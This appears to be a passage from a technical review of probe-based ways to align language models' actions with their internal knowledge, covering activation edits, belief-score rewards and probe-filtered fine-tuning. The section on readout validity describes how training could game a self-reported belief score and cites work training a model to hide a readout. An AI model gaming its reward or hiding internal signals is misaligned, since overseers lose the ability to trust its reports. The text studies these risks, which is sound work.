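On TruthfulQA, the best version closes 86% of the gap between the model and the probe for Llama but only 25% for Qwen. No single number of layers works best everywhere, so choosing the best column after seeing the test results would slightly overstate the gain.

After the edit to one layer of Qwen, the action probe at that layer favours the same option as the knowledge probe on every question, because multiplying the scores by 30 doesn't change their order. Yet Qwen's final choice agreed with the knowledge probe on only 64.0% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 61.8% before the edit. Although the action probe had predicted the model's choices well, the later layers must rely largely on something in the state other than what that probe measures.

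Tailoring the edit to each question, as KAPPA does, doesn't always help. Park and colleagues compared KAPPA with a fixed vector, the average difference between the model's states after a correct option and after an incorrect one. Adding this vector at a single layer raised Qwen's TruthfulQA accuracy to 61.1%, slightly above one-layer KAPPA. Llama reached 62.3% with the fixed vector, well below KAPPA.

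Probes fitted to one dataset mostly didn't work on others. Among the better transfers, probes from TruthfulQA raised Llama's agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points, while probes fitted to BBQ-Age itself raised it by at least 15. Park and colleagues measured transfer by agreement, so these gains don't show how many more answers were right.

They also tested the edit with the options removed, so that Qwen wrote out its answers, but kept the probes from the multiple-choice version. The edit raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, barely changed it on BBQ-Age and lowered it from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. The TruthfulQA gain is at most about 20 questions, and it is hard to interpret because the probes score the first to fourth options, which had been removed. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy without any edit rose from 47.8% to 91.6% when it wrote out its answers, so the simplest way to improve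 them was to let it do the calculation.

### Rewarding actions that match a belief score

Training can make a model's actions follow its knowledge without a probe or an edit at run time. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions with a search engine. At each step, the model either searches again or gives its final answer, and training rewards it for choosing the action that matches its own estimate of whether it can answer.

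The estimate doesn't come from a hidden-state probe. In a separate prompt with the same question and search results, Qi and colleagues ask the model whether it can answer confidently, with yes or no as the only replies. The belief score is

*b* = P(Yes) − P(No),

where the two probabilities sum to 1. An answer matches the belief score if *b* is positive, and a search matches if *b* is negative. Since *b* is positive exactly when the logit for yes is higher, this is another logit margin and can have a shifted threshold. A model that said yes to every question would earn the bonus only by answering, however little it knew.

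The total reward for an attempt is

*R* = *C*(1 + 0.1*S*),

where *C* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the share of steps where the action matched. A correct answer with three matches in four steps earns 1.075, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The bonus is small, but it can matter a lot. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares five attempts at each question and rescales the differences between their rewards. If all five are correct, the bonus alone determines which attempts it reinforces.

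Before each decision, the model also receives a randomly chosen candidate action (search or answer) and has to check whether that action is appropriate. The table shows average results on seven question-answering datasets for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GiGPO is the strongest competing training method that Qi and colleagues tested.

| Training | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
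| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 |
| Full MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| No belief bonus | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| No candidate to check | 40.4% | 1.38 |
| Bonus also for wrong final answers | 39.6% | 1.12 |
| Bonus based only on search steps | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| Bonus based only on answer steps | 42.4% | 2.56 |

Removing the belief bonus left accuracy almost unchanged but raised the number of searches by a third. The bonus therefore mainly reduced searching, and the accuracy improvement over GiGPO must come from other parts of the training. Rewarding matches even when the final answer was wrong led the model to stop searching too early, so the correctness condition matters.

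Differences of a point or so may be noise. When Qi and colleagues raised the weight of the bonus from 0.1 to 0.3, accuracy fell to 39.8%, but at 0.4 it rose back to 41.6%. The advantage over GiGPO is more convincing because it also appeared with a 7-billion-parameter model (45.4% against 43.9%), with Llama and with a second training algorithm.

### Fine-tuning on the probe's predictions

An and colleagues use a hidden-state probe to choose training examples for a model that should say "I don't know" when it can't answer. They fit the probe to 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, using the final-layer state at the last token of each question. They then apply it to the remaining training questions and measure each state's distance from the probe's boundary. This distance is |*w*·*h* + *b*| divided by the length of *w*, where *h* is the state and *w* and *b* are the probe's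 weights and bias.

They keep only the 25% of questions farthest from the probe's boundary, because the probe is unreliable near it, with an AUC below 0.6 in the nearest tenth of the questions. If the probe predicts that the model can answer, the training target is the correct answer. Otherwise the target is "I don't know". When the probe wrongly predicts that the model can answer, fine-tuning teaches the model to state a fact it may not have known, which could encourage guessing.

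An and colleagues measure reliability by combining how well the model answers questions it could answer before and how well it declines the others. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the score was 77.6 with the farthest questions, 74.6 with a middle group and 73.2 with the nearest. Using the probe's labels without discarding any questions gave 73.3. A method that kept only questions with ten correct or ten incorrect sampled answers reached 76.2, so the probe's advantage over repeated sampling is small. On Natural Questions, a dataset of search-engine queries that they hadn't used for training, the probe with the farthest questions scored 61.6 and the sampling method scored 60.0.

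A combined score can hide a large loss of correct answers. In another test, the prompt included a passage that contained the answer:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% |
| All questions with probe labels | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% |
| Farthest 25% only | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |

The two trained models have almost the same reliability score, 61.0 and 61.8. But training on the farthest questions reduced wrong answers by only another 3.8 points, while reducing correct ones by 15.8 points. The published scores imply that the model declined about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with about 11% without the filter. The filter worked better when the probe read the state after a written answer, raising correct answers from 54.8% to 55.8% and reducing wrong ones from 11.9% to 9.2%.

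The proportion of "I don't know" examples also affects the result. When An and colleagues increased the share of questions with ordinary answers, the model gave more answers, both correct and wrong. The mix of examples therefore acts like a threshold for answering. Keeping only the farthest questions can change that mix, so a fair comparison of the filters must keep it constant.

### Whether the readout remains valid

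Qi and colleagues compute the belief score with the model they are training, so rewarding agreement can move the belief towards the action as well as the action towards the belief. For example, a model that always searches once and then answers could learn to reply "no" before the search and "yes" afterwards. Every action would then match the belief score, but the score would only show whether a search had taken place. Withholding the bonus from wrong answers wouldn't prevent this, since the model would still earn the full bonus whenever its answer was right.

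To address this circularity, Qi and colleagues had another language model, which didn't see the belief score, judge whether each final answer came too early. It judged 35.6% of GiGPO's answers and 30.1% of MetaRAG's to be too early. This supports the claim that MetaRAG stops too early less often, but MetaRAG also searches more, which would lower the rate even if the belief score were uninformative. The version without the belief bonus searches even more and would be a better comparison.

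Training with MetaRAG doesn't seem to have damaged a different uncertainty signal, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. Perplexity separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an average AUC of 0.595 before training and 0.602 after MetaRAG. The AUC fell to between 0.575 and 0.589 with three other training methods. However, this signal was weak to begin with and isn't the one that determined the reward.

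A more direct test would be to force the model to answer at each step and compare how well the belief score predicts a correct answer, measured by AUC, before and after training. If the AUC falls while the score's agreement with the action rises, the score has become less informative. Training can break a readout, as when Dingeto trained a model to hide one, but that training targeted the signal deliberately, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary rewards have the same effect.

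### When edits fail to correct the errors

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report much less success with edits to the hidden state. They gave models 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%, and correctly treated 84.4% of the other cases as benign. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982.

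Basu and colleagues subtract the model's hazard detection rate, 45.1%, from the probe's AUC, 98.2%, and describe the result as a 53-point gap between knowledge and output. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the detection rate is measured at one threshold and ignores false alarms, whereas the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold and takes the benign cases into account. A model that called every case hazardous would detect 100% of the hazards, so the same subtraction would make its output look better than the probe.

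One fair comparison is between the detection rates of the probe and the model at the model's false-alarm rate. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, it would detect about 97% of hazards, 52 points more than the model. Another comparison converts the model's detection and false-alarm rates to an AUC under the same assumption, which gives about 0.73, or 0.25 below the probe's. The first gap happens to be close to the published figure, but the size of the gap depends on the measure.

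The probe may also be detecting where the cases came from. Physicians wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 of the hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, with only 12 hazards. A classifier that called every physician-written case hazardous and every real message benign would have an AUC of 0.83 without any medical knowledge. Even at layer 3, where the probe did worst, its AUC was 0.954, which suggests that fairly simple features of the text are enough to separate hazardous cases from benign ones. The AUC within each set of cases would be much better evidence that the probe detects hazards. The probe also used states averaged over the whole prompt, so its success doesn't show that the information was available at the end of the prompt.

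Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of edit. The counts below cover only the hazards.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing medical concepts in a model built around them | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Fixing features found by a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Moving the layer-22 state towards detected cases | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Adding a vector at layer 23, highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

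The first row gives results on the physician-written cases for Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of named concepts. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards but made the model miss 29 it had detected, so choosing relevant concepts gave no advantage.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of learned features, ideally with few of them active at once. The one in this study had 1,455 active features per token. Changing either the 20 most relevant features or random ones had no effect on any hazard. Without a comparison edit that does change the answers, we can't tell whether the features don't matter or the intervention was too weak.

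The last edit helped the most, but it didn't test the hazard probe's direction. Its vector ran from the average state of missed hazards to the average state of detected ones. Both groups contained only hazardous cases, so the vector describes a difference in how the model responds to hazards. Its cosine with the direction from benign to hazardous cases was 0.50. At a tenth of the strength, the edit corrected 5 missed hazards, fewer than the 7 that a random direction corrected.

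These results are good evidence that a highly accurate probe doesn't guarantee an effective edit, which agrees with the KAPPA results for Qwen. A system could still use the probe directly, by showing a warning whenever its score is high, much as Cheng and colleagues override the tool decision. No later layer could undo that warning. But if the probe mostly recognises physician-written cases, the warning would fail on real patient messages.

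### How to judge a correction

An evaluation should first report accuracy on the task, together with the number of tool calls or declined questions. Agreement with the probe can't be the main measure of success, because a method can reach perfect agreement by copying the probe's errors. The evaluation should compare the method with the original model, each constant policy (such as never calling the tool), and the original model with a fitted threshold on its logit margin.

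Missed calls and needless calls need separate rates in tool use, as do missed hazards and false alarms in medical warnings. The table of Basu and colleagues' edits doesn't include benign cases, so it can't show whether the strongest vector detected more hazards by raising more false alarms.

Researchers should also count the correct actions that the method damages. Suppose a method corrects a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *d* of the correct actions. If the original error rate is *e*, accuracy changes by

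*ec* − (1 − *e*)*d*.

For the vector at layer 23, *c* is 24% and *d* is 6%. The vector improves hazard detection because the model misses 55% of hazards. With the same two rates, it would do more harm than good in a model that missed fewer than about 20%. The correction should therefore be retested whenever the underlying model improves.

As with a probe, developers should test on tasks they did not use for fitting or for choosing settings, including the strength of an edit. For arithmetic, they could hold out whole templates and test the complete system on them.

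After training, the old probe may no longer fit the model's hidden states, and what the model can do unaided may have changed. Researchers therefore need to label the questions again and fit a new probe on part of the data. If the new probe works but the old one doesn't, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail while the model can still answer the questions, training may have made the information harder for a linear probe to read. If researchers edit the hidden state, the new probe should read a later layer, because scores at the edited layer may only reflect the edit.
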